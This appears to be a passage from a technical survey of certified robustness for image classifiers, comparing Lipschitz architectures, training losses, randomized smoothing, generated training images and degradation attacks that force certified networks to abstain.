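On CIFAR-10, CRM certified 64.2% of test images at 36/255 with a clean accuracy of 74.8%, while the GloRo network of the same size certified 58.4% with a clean accuracy of 77.0%. CRM used ReLU, which had lowered GloRo's result by seven points. On MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues report a lead of 7.5 points over earlier methods, but they leave out GloRo's result with MinMax, 62.8%, which is 0.6 points below their own. On Tiny ImageNet, CRM certified 18.0% with a clean accuracy of 24.0%. They describe this as on par with the best methods, although GloRo certified 22.4% with a clean accuracy of 35.5%. The CRM network certifies three quarters of its correct answers there, a larger share than GloRo, but it gets far fewer answers right. This is consistent with a loss that keeps widening the margins of inputs the network already classifies correctly,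 but it doesn't prove that the loss is responsible, because the runs also differ from GloRo's in the bound and the activation.

### Weakening the pull on wide margins

Lai and colleagues designed their loss to do the opposite. Logit annealing multiplies the loss of Prach and Lampert by a factor that shrinks as an input becomes safe:

$$\ell_{\text{LA}}=-T\,(1-q_y)^{\beta}\log q_y,$$

where $q_y$ is the probability of the true class after subtracting the offset $\xi$ from its score and dividing all scores by $T$. The factor $(1-q_y)^\beta$ comes from the focal loss, which researchers introduced for object detection. Lai and colleagues set $T=0.75$, $\xi=2$ and $\beta=5$ for most of their experiments.

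The table compares the pull of four losses in the two-class case. It uses $\gamma=0.5$ for the regularizer and Lai and colleagues' values of $T$ and $\xi$ in the last two columns. In a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying robustness for a perturbation budget of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularizer | Offset and temperature | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
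| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |

As the margin grows from 0.2 to 2, the pull of logit annealing falls by a factor of 18, compared with 3.8 for plain cross-entropy, 1.8 for offset and temperature, and 1.5 with the regularizer. Like a hinge loss, logit annealing therefore pulls strongly on inputs that are misclassified or barely correct, but it has no sharp corner at the target.

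The certified radii on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. Cross-entropy gave a median radius of 0.258 and a variance of 0.073. The regularizer raised the median to 0.275 but also raised the variance to 0.100, so much of its extra margin went to images that already had large margins. Logit annealing had the highest median, 0.284, with a variance of only 0.080.

The effect on accuracy is smaller. For a ten-layer network built from Lai and colleagues' own orthogonal layers, the clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255 were, in per cent:

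| Dataset | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularizer | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 / 62.1 / 29.2 | – | 76.9 / 63.4 / 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5 / 34.1 / 14.4 | 48.4 / 34.7 / 15.4 | 48.6 / 35.4 / 16.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.0 / 26.3 / 10.3 | 38.5 / 27.1 / 11.7 | 39.4 / 28.1 / 11.6 |

Lai and colleagues compared logit annealing with the regularizer again, using other widths and other orthogonal layers. At 36/255, logit annealing led by at most 1.1 points in fifteen of the sixteen pairs of runs and tied in the other.

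None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the annealing factor, because cross-entropy also lacks the offset and the temperature. A run with $\beta=0$, which is Prach and Lampert's loss, would isolate it, but the published values start at 1. On CIFAR-100, going from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=7$ changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than a quarter of a percentage point and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. More annealing reduces the number of inputs certified at large radii, as the formula suggests, without certifying many more at small radii. Most of the gain over cross-entropy may come from the offset and temperature.

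In Lai and colleagues' larger networks, which combine logit annealing with EMMA, the trade-off depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, their medium-sized BRONet gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 36/255, but lost 2.0 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, the new loss improved an existing network at every budget, with the largest gain, 1.8 points, at 108/255. When they added four million generated images to CIFAR-10, the loss instead raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3. They acknowledge that their results at large budgets are less consistent and that they tuned the settings on one small network.

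### What the capacity theorem proves

Lai and colleagues motivate logit annealing with a theorem. They argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, so the certificate regularizer cannot lower the loss of every input at once. Their measure of capacity is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$, which is how well the best function in a class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on a given sample. The theorem uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input, 0 for a margin of at least $\tau$, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training inputs,

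$$\hat R_\tau\ \ge\ P_e-2\,\mathfrak R-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_\tau$ is the average ramp loss on the training set and $P_e$ is the network's error rate on new inputs. The lower the capacity, the higher this lower limit on the training loss.

The proof combines two inequalities and rearranges them. The ramp loss on new inputs exceeds the training loss by at most the last two terms, which is a standard result. The ramp loss is also at least the error rate, because every misclassified input counts as 1.

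Written this way, the inequality is about overfitting. With 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.016, so if the complexity were zero, the training loss could be at most 0.016 below the error rate on new images. The inequality doesn't limit the margins of correctly classified images. A network that gets 20% of images wrong and gives all the others enormous margins satisfies it. Lai and colleagues treat $P_e$ as fixed but unknown, although training changes it. For a network with no errors, the lower limit on the training loss would be zero or less.

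Their bound on the complexity $\mathfrak R$ is also too loose for the theorem to be useful on images. The bound is $L/\tau$ times the average length of the inputs. A CIFAR image with colour values around 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length of about 28, so with $L=1$ and $\tau=2$ the bound is 14. The theorem then implies only that the training loss is at least about −28, which is already known because the loss cannot be negative. The bound does not shrink as the training set grows, although they cite large data sets as one reason for limited capacity.

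The average of the regularizing term equals the average ramp loss minus one, but only if $\tau$ is the largest margin in the training set and $\gamma=1/\tau$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the equality fails once any margin exceeds $1/\gamma$.

Lai and colleagues' measurements support their case better. No training image in their experiment had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased $\gamma$. Something therefore limits the margins, but it could be the architecture, the optimiser or the distances between images rather than the Lipschitz constant itself. Leino and colleagues' theorem on finite sets shows that every training image can meet its target under a Lipschitz bound alone, as long as images with different labels are far enough apart. The argument for allocating margin carefully doesn't need the capacity theorem, because two neighbouring images with different labels have to share the distance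 between them.

### Average radius in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has the same problem in a sharper form. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p_A$ the probability that the network gives the right label to a noisy copy of the image. When only one other label competes, the certified radius is

$$r=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is zero at $p_A=0.5$ and goes to infinity as $p_A$ approaches 1.

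In *MACER* (2020), Zhai, Dan and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers by maximising this radius directly, without running attacks during training. Their loss adds a hinge term to cross-entropy. For each image the smoothed classifier gets right, this term penalises the amount by which the radius falls short of a threshold. The threshold is necessary because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ approaches infinity near 1, so without it the images with the largest radii would produce the largest gradients.

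Papers on smoothing commonly report the average certified radius over the test set, counting errors as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) criticize this measure in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. A method can raise the average by improving only on easy images, because the radius grows quickly as $p_A$ approaches 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.5 to 0.75 makes a doubtful prediction fairly reliable and adds $0.67s$ to the radius, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds $0.76s$ even though the image was already secure.

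Even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. A classifier that always answers "cat" is correct on a tenth of CIFAR-10 images, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 noisy samples and an error rate of 0.1%, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is about $3.8s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier's average radius is about $0.38s$. Both radii grow without limit as the number of samples increases.

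They also found that existing training methods had increased the average radius while making networks less robust on hard images. To show that a network can score well this way, they neglected the hard images, for example by discarding them from the training set, and achieved the best average radius on CIFAR-10 up to that time. They recommend that the field stop using average radius as a measure.

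Certified accuracy at a fixed budget is harder to inflate, because each image counts at most once, however large its radius. But the ranking of networks then depends on the budget. Losch and colleagues trained two Tiny ImageNet networks with different CLL settings. The first is 0.6 points ahead at a budget of 36/255, while the second is 3.1 points ahead at 108/255.

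## 2021 to 2026: what certification costs in accuracy

Changing the loss usually moves certified accuracy at 36/255 by one or two percentage points. Between 2021 and 2026, the best deterministic result on CIFAR-10 rose from about 59% to 81.7%, so most of the gain must have come from other changes. The main candidates are new layers, larger networks and artificially generated training images.

A certifiable network classifies fewer clean images correctly than an ordinary one, and it cannot certify all the images it classifies correctly. Reducing one of these shortfalls does not necessarily reduce the other.

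### The results since 2023

Hu and colleagues introduced the LiResNet architecture together with EMMA. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), from the same group, enlarged the architecture. Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet in 2025, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a network of up to two billion parameters. LipNeXt is the newest image classifier in Brau and colleagues' tutorial. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

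| Network | Loss | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | EMMA | no | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| LiResNet | EMMA | yes | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 | – |
| LiResNet, enlarged | EMMA | no | 81.0 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 40.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 | 47.3 / 35.3 |
| LiResNet, enlarged | EMMA | yes | 87.0 / 78.1 | 61.0 / 48.4 | – | 50.9 / 38.4 |
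| BRONet | EMMA with logit annealing | no | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| BRONet | EMMA with logit annealing | yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 / 49.1 | – | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | EMMA | no | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | EMMA | yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy on all four data sets, but some of its leads are smaller when it is compared with stronger earlier results. On Tiny ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compare it with an enlarged LiResNet at 26.2% and BRONet at 29.0%, but the original, smaller LiResNet had already reached 30.6%, or 33.6% with generated images.

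The LipNeXt paper claims a three-point lead on ImageNet. That lead holds against BRONet trained without generated images, but adding those images brings BRONet to 40.7% certified accuracy, half a point below LipNeXt, with about a twentieth as many parameters (86 million). Training LipNeXt with generated images might restore its lead, but nobody has yet published that result on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 55.2% also looks odd. That network loses 8.4 points from clean accuracy to 36/255 and another 16.0 from 36/255 to 72/255. Over the same two steps, BRONet loses 12.5 and 11.4 points, and the next smaller LipNeXt loses 10.9 and 12.7. The figure may be right, but a misprint could also explain the pattern.

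From the first LiResNet to LipNeXt, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 11.4 points and certified accuracy by 6.2. LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of its correct answers, 72% instead of 77%. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is still far below the roughly 76% of a standard 50-layer residual network.

### Larger radii

The ranking on CIFAR-10 changes as the budget grows. In the next table, AOL stands for the almost-orthogonal layers that Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, together with their loss, which has an offset and a temperature.

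| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of these networks but, among those trained only on real images, the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. (Losch and colleagues list 51.3% at that radius for SLL, another network trained with an offset and a temperature. The LipNeXt paper prints 47.1% for it.)

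Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises its clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson saw certified accuracy fall further as they kept enlarging the network. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones. When they trained with generated images, doubling the network's size again improved the results at every radius.

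The same Euclidean budget also allows a smaller change per colour value on larger images. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 36/255 allows about two thirds of a brightness step per value. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the same budget allows less than a tenth of a step per value. Allowing two thirds of a step on ImageNet requires a budget of 1. The ImageNet results at that radius are therefore more comparable to the CIFAR-10 results at 36/255, and they are much lower.

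At a budget of 1, the first LiResNet had 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 41.0% and 22.4%, which is the eight-point gain in certified accuracy that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report. However, LipNeXt certifies only 55% of its correct answers, compared with 76% for LiResNet.

Much of that gain may come from size. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, about forty times as many as the 51 million of the LiResNet in this comparison. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points, and at that rate the roughly five doublings between the two networks would add about seven. But LiResNet might not have improved at the same rate, and LipNeXt's main purpose was to make such sizes practical.

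### Linear residual blocks

Hu and colleagues designed LiResNet because the Lipschitz bound for ordinary residual networks gets very loose with depth. Each block in an ordinary residual network computes $r(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network of two or three layers. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the usual bound for the block is $1+K_g$. This bound is exact only if $g$ preserves the direction that it stretches most.

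In a high-dimensional space, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If the output of $g$ is perpendicular to its input, the block stretches that input by only $\sqrt{1+K_g^2}$. For $K_g=1$, this factor is 1.41, while the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the bound grows to 4,096, compared with 64 for the smaller factor.

LiResNet uses a single convolution for $g$, with no activation inside the block:

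$$r(x)=x+\mathrm{Conv}(x).$$

The whole block is then linear and equivalent to one convolution. Its kernel is the original one with 1 added to the central entry that connects each channel to itself. The power method can therefore find the spectral norm of the whole block, without adding the norms of two branches. MaxMin activations between the blocks supply the nonlinearity.

A plain convolution can compute anything the block can, so the block's benefit must come from training. The direct path from input to output helps gradients travel through many layers. With twelve blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet certified 66.3% of test images, an ordinary residual network 60.0% and a plain convolutional network 59.2%. With eighteen blocks, the plain network failed to train.

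LiResNet's advantage over the plain network is smaller when each design has the depth that suits it. With six blocks, the plain network certified 64.0% and LiResNet 65.5%. Adding blocks raised LiResNet's figure slowly, to 66.9% at thirty blocks. Widening it from 64 to 512 channels added 2.3 points.

Transformers, which dominate other areas of machine learning, have not yet benefited. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the bounds for substitutes that do have one are loose. The best such transformer that Hu and colleagues trained reached 63.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

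### Reflections and rotations

BRONet keeps the overall layout of LiResNet but makes its convolutions orthogonal, so that they preserve the length of every vector. Its block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer builds an orthogonal matrix $W$ from an unrestricted matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows:

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

This is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, when $V=(1,1)^\top$, it sends $(3,1)$ to $(-1,-3)$, which has the same length. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately to each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform.

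The BRO formula computes an orthogonal convolution exactly, whereas two leading earlier designs approximate one by repeated steps. It also uses less time and memory. However, one BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because all its eigenvalues are 1 or −1. A deep network of BRO layers still performs at least as well as one with the earlier designs.

LipNeXt removes the conversion from $V$ to $W$. Each weight matrix $X$ starts out orthogonal, and the optimiser moves it only through other orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would add a small matrix to $X$ and spoil the property. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson instead multiply:

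$$X\leftarrow X\exp(A),\qquad A=-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(X^\top G-G^\top X\big),$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (In practice they also average past gradients.) Swapping the rows and columns of $A$ reverses its sign, and the exponential of any matrix with that property is orthogonal. In two dimensions, $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by a small angle.

A matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but a large network's training steps are small, so the first few terms of the series $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$ are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after the $A^2$ term lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, which adds up to 1% after 100,000 identical steps. The method therefore resets every singular value to 1 once per epoch. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 72.3%.

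The method works on square matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt must combine information from neighbouring positions another way. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that, if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only when all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Averaging neighbours, for instance, does not preserve length, because it turns the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 into zeros. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, with a sixteenth of the total going in each of four directions, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices before and after.

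Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on both shifting some channels and leaving others in place. It drops to 53.6% with no shift. It drops to 67.4% if every channel shifts, perhaps because the network loses information about original positions.

Shifts and matrix products also run quickly in 16-bit arithmetic. On the same hardware, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a tenth of that size. Brau and colleagues caution that at low precision the Lipschitz bound depends on rounding throughout training.

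### The size of each gain

Several published comparisons change one component at a time, so the effect of the loss function can be compared with the effects of the other components. The entries are changes in percentage points, with certified accuracy measured at a radius of 36/255.

| Change | Data | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-class loss to EMMA | three smaller data sets | −3.6 to +0.8 | +0.1 to +1.5 |
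| Adding logit annealing | ImageNet | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Simpler pooling in LiResNet | ImageNet | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| BRO layers in LiResNet | ImageNet | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Linear instead of ordinary residual blocks, depth 12 | CIFAR-10 | +6.4 | +6.3 |
| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| Generated images, BRONet | CIFAR-10 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| Generated images, BRONet | ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.1 |

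Training on generated images and switching to linear residual blocks bring the largest gains, several times the gain from a new loss. Once a network has a tight Lipschitz bound, the type of layer matters little. Lai and colleagues trained seven layer types in the LiResNet layout on CIFAR-10 with generated images, and certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO layers came first, 0.2 points ahead of LiResNet's own convolutions. Some of the lower-scoring designs had fewer layers because of memory limits.

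The loss matters more at larger radii, where Losch and colleagues gained up to 8.9 points by replacing it. The loss also determines whether a network achieves high clean accuracy or high certified accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

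### Generated images and the size of the data set

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step. Hu and colleagues trained one on each data set's own training images, generated a million labelled images with it, and filled half of every training batch with them. Certified accuracy rose by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. Later work, which used newer generators and, for CIFAR-10, four million images, gained between six and nine points on the two CIFAR data sets.

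Generated images also help methods other than LiResNet. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained four existing methods with one to ten million added generated images and found improvements in both the Euclidean and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points for a GloRo network and by 8.1 points for SortNet, an $\ell_\infty$ method whose certified accuracy had been only 9.2%. According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy keeps rising with more generated images.

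Two explanations have been proposed for why the generated images help. Altstidl and colleagues found that the images act as a regularizer. SortNet normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% on the original CIFAR-10 images, but raised it slightly with generated images, from 41.3% to 41.8%.

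*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* offers a different explanation, that generated images are easier to classify on average. On this account, hard images contribute little to robustness, so with a smaller proportion of them, training can focus on a robust boundary. The paper cites as evidence that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. This cannot be the whole explanation, because training on generated images alone led to overfitting and worse results.

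Prach and Lampert measured how the amount of real data affects certified accuracy. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computing time constant. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-100 too, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, flattening out near chance level and near 100%. More computing time on the same images helped much less.

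Convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well when trained for long enough. This is surprising because convolutions account for much of the success of ordinary image classifiers.

By this measure, a generated image adds much less to certified accuracy than a real one. Four million generated images enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set about eightyfold, or more than six doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by about thirty points, but LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt gained only six to eight. Gains are likely to flatten somewhat at this level of accuracy. Another probable reason is that the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs and can add only limited information to them. Prach and Lampert report, however, that the upward trend continues when they add generated images.

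Brau and colleagues describe an adversarial training study by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in which a network trained on 300 million generated images reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Images of different classes do not seem to lie so close together that accuracy and robustness are incompatible at the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that many standard data sets are separated well enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist.

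An experiment by Prach and Lampert supports them. They trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, with an offset of $\sqrt2$ in the loss, which corresponds to a radius of 1. The network certified almost every training image at that radius. Certified images with different labels must therefore be at least 2 apart, far more than the 0.28 that a budget of 36/255 requires. Certified accuracy on new images remained much lower.

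The same experiment is relevant to the argument that certifiable networks are too small. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, Bubeck and Sellke showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that learning a smooth boundary takes $d$ times as many parameters as learning a non-smooth one, where $d$ is the number of input values. If a network that needn't be smooth requires about one parameter per training image, a smooth one requires about 150 million parameters for CIFAR-10, which the larger LipNeXts have, and nearly 200 billion for ImageNet, about a hundred times as many as the largest LipNeXt has. This estimate is crude because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

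Network capacity seems to limit certified accuracy on ImageNet, while a shortage of data seems to limit it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, existing networks can already fit the training images robustly, and enlarging LipNeXt without new data made it worse at larger radii. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson widened the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels in steps that each roughly doubled its parameters. Certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points at every step, with no sign of levelling off.

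Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which learning a robust classifier takes far more data than learning an accurate one. Each input has many large features, each equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. The large features also determine the label, through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to every combination. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. A robust classifier cannot use it, because a small perturbation can erase it, and has to learn the label for each combination separately.

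For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about four million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so a robust classifier trained on them can do little better than guess on the rest. A perfect robust classifier exists, but 50,000 examples are too few to learn it.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to sort the directions in which the images vary, from most variance to least, and kept only some of them.

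| Components kept, out of 3,072 | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| The first 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| The last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

The directions with little variance contain most of the information an ordinary network needs, but small perturbations can overwrite it. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% certified accuracy. A certifiable network has to give up much of the faint detail that ordinary networks rely on, which is a good explanation for its lower clean accuracy. This also explains why more data helps, since the network has to learn from larger features, which generalize less readily.

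Certified networks now lose little clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, about the same as the 93.2% that Prach and Lampert got from their architecture with an ordinary objective. The loss is much larger with more classes. The best ordinary networks score in the high nineties on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but LipNeXt gets only 63.6% on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues found a similar steep decline as they added ImageNet classes.

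Ambiguous labels also limit accuracy, because if people would disagree about 5% of images, no classifier can be expected to match all the labels. Requiring robustness can lower this limit further. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2, with class A below 1 and class B above. A classifier that splits the line at 1 is perfectly accurate, but a perturbation of 0.1 can push any input between 0.9 and 1.1 across the boundary, so certified accuracy at that budget can't exceed 90%.

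*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates an upper limit on certified robust accuracy from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. In one experiment with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a small network was certified robust on 84.2% of inputs, about 1.5 points below the calculated limit.

For photographs, the calculation depends on an estimate of how the classes overlap, because nobody knows the true distribution of images. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, since ordinary networks predict nearly all the test labels correctly and the training images lie far apart. It may matter more on ImageNet, where some photographs are mislabelled or show several objects.

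### Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Smoothed classifiers still certify far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying each image, and certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters, classifies only 57.0% correctly even without any perturbation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Carlini and colleagues used large models that others had already trained, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet.

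Smoothing also gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider even the usual 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee.

Smoothing is also much slower than LiResNet, which certifies all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set in less than a minute. At 100,000 passes per image, smoothing would need five billion passes for the whole set, so researchers usually test it on 1% or 2% of the images.

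The number of passes grows much more slowly as the permitted error rate $\alpha$ falls than the exponential rate Hu and colleagues report. If all $n$ noisy copies of an image get the same label, the statistical lower limit on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The number does grow exponentially when the radius is increased without adding more noise.

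On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks have overtaken the original form of smoothing. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* lists the certified accuracy of original smoothing as 61.0% at a radius of 0.25 and 43.0% at 0.5. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 68.6% at 72/255 (about 0.28) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42).

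## 2022 to 2026: forced abstentions and unsound certificates

An output of $\bot$ from a GloRo network means only that the input has no certificate at the chosen budget. The top ordinary class may still be correct. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, for example, correctly classifies 11.8% of CIFAR-10 test images without certifying them. Whoever deploys such a network has to decide whether to return the label with a warning, discard the input, or pass it to a person or a slower program.

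A margin-trained network has no $\bot$, but its certifier applies the same margin test, and the user faces the same decision. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) remove $\bot$ from GloRo networks after training and apply the margin test to the remaining scores.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade, in which a second certified network handles the inputs on which the first abstains, can be less robust than its parts. The first network might certify an image as "cat" but abstain on a slightly altered copy, which the second network then certifies as "dog". Each certificate is correct for its own network, but the label the user sees has changed within the perturbation budget.

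### Forcing a network to abstain

An attacker who can't change a label may still make the system withhold it. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this a degradation attack in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* and demonstrate it against leading certified defences. Suppose a clean input lies $1.5\varepsilon$ from the nearest decision boundary, so it passes a check at $\varepsilon$. Moving it by $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary keeps its label the same but leaves it only $0.5\varepsilon$ away, so even a perfect check now fails. The points across the boundary that cause the failure may include no valid input, in which case the refusal protects nobody. A tighter bound cannot remove the problem, which comes from checking local robustness at whatever input arrives.

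Clean inputs with enough margin are safe from this. Let $m_i(x)=f_j(x)-f_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $j$ over rival $i$, and suppose that $m_i(x)>2\varepsilon K_{ji}$ for every rival. A perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce each lead by at most $\varepsilon K_{ji}$, so

$$m_i(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m_i(x)-\varepsilon K_{ji}\ >\ \varepsilon K_{ji}.$$

The perturbed input keeps its label and still passes the check at $\varepsilon$. The cat photograph, with its certified radius of 0.9, lacks this protection at a budget of 0.5 because its lead over "truck" could fall from 3.6 to 1.6, below the 2.0 that the check requires.

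The same argument works for interval bounds, because the box of half-width $\varepsilon$ around the perturbed input lies inside the box of half-width $2\varepsilon$ around the clean input, and shrinking a box never widens the intervals.

The doubled radius is a requirement on clean inputs, and a developer can train for it or measure how many test inputs meet it. Doubling the threshold of the deployed check as well would let an attacker push more inputs below it. In general, if the deployed check uses a radius $\rho$, a clean input needs a certified radius above $\rho+\varepsilon$. The global robustness of Leino and colleagues needs only $\rho=\varepsilon/2$, so the requirement on clean inputs falls to $1.5\varepsilon$.

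The results that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list at 36/255 and 72/255 show what the doubling costs. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
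| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 |

An attacker limited to 36/255 can neither change the answer nor force an abstention on the images in the last column. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, another 14.4% of the test set is certified when clean, but an attacker may be able to force an abstention on it. On Tiny ImageNet, BRONet loses a third of its certified images. The true losses may be smaller, since an attack succeeds only where the network's output changes quickly enough. AOL loses the least, 7.6 points.

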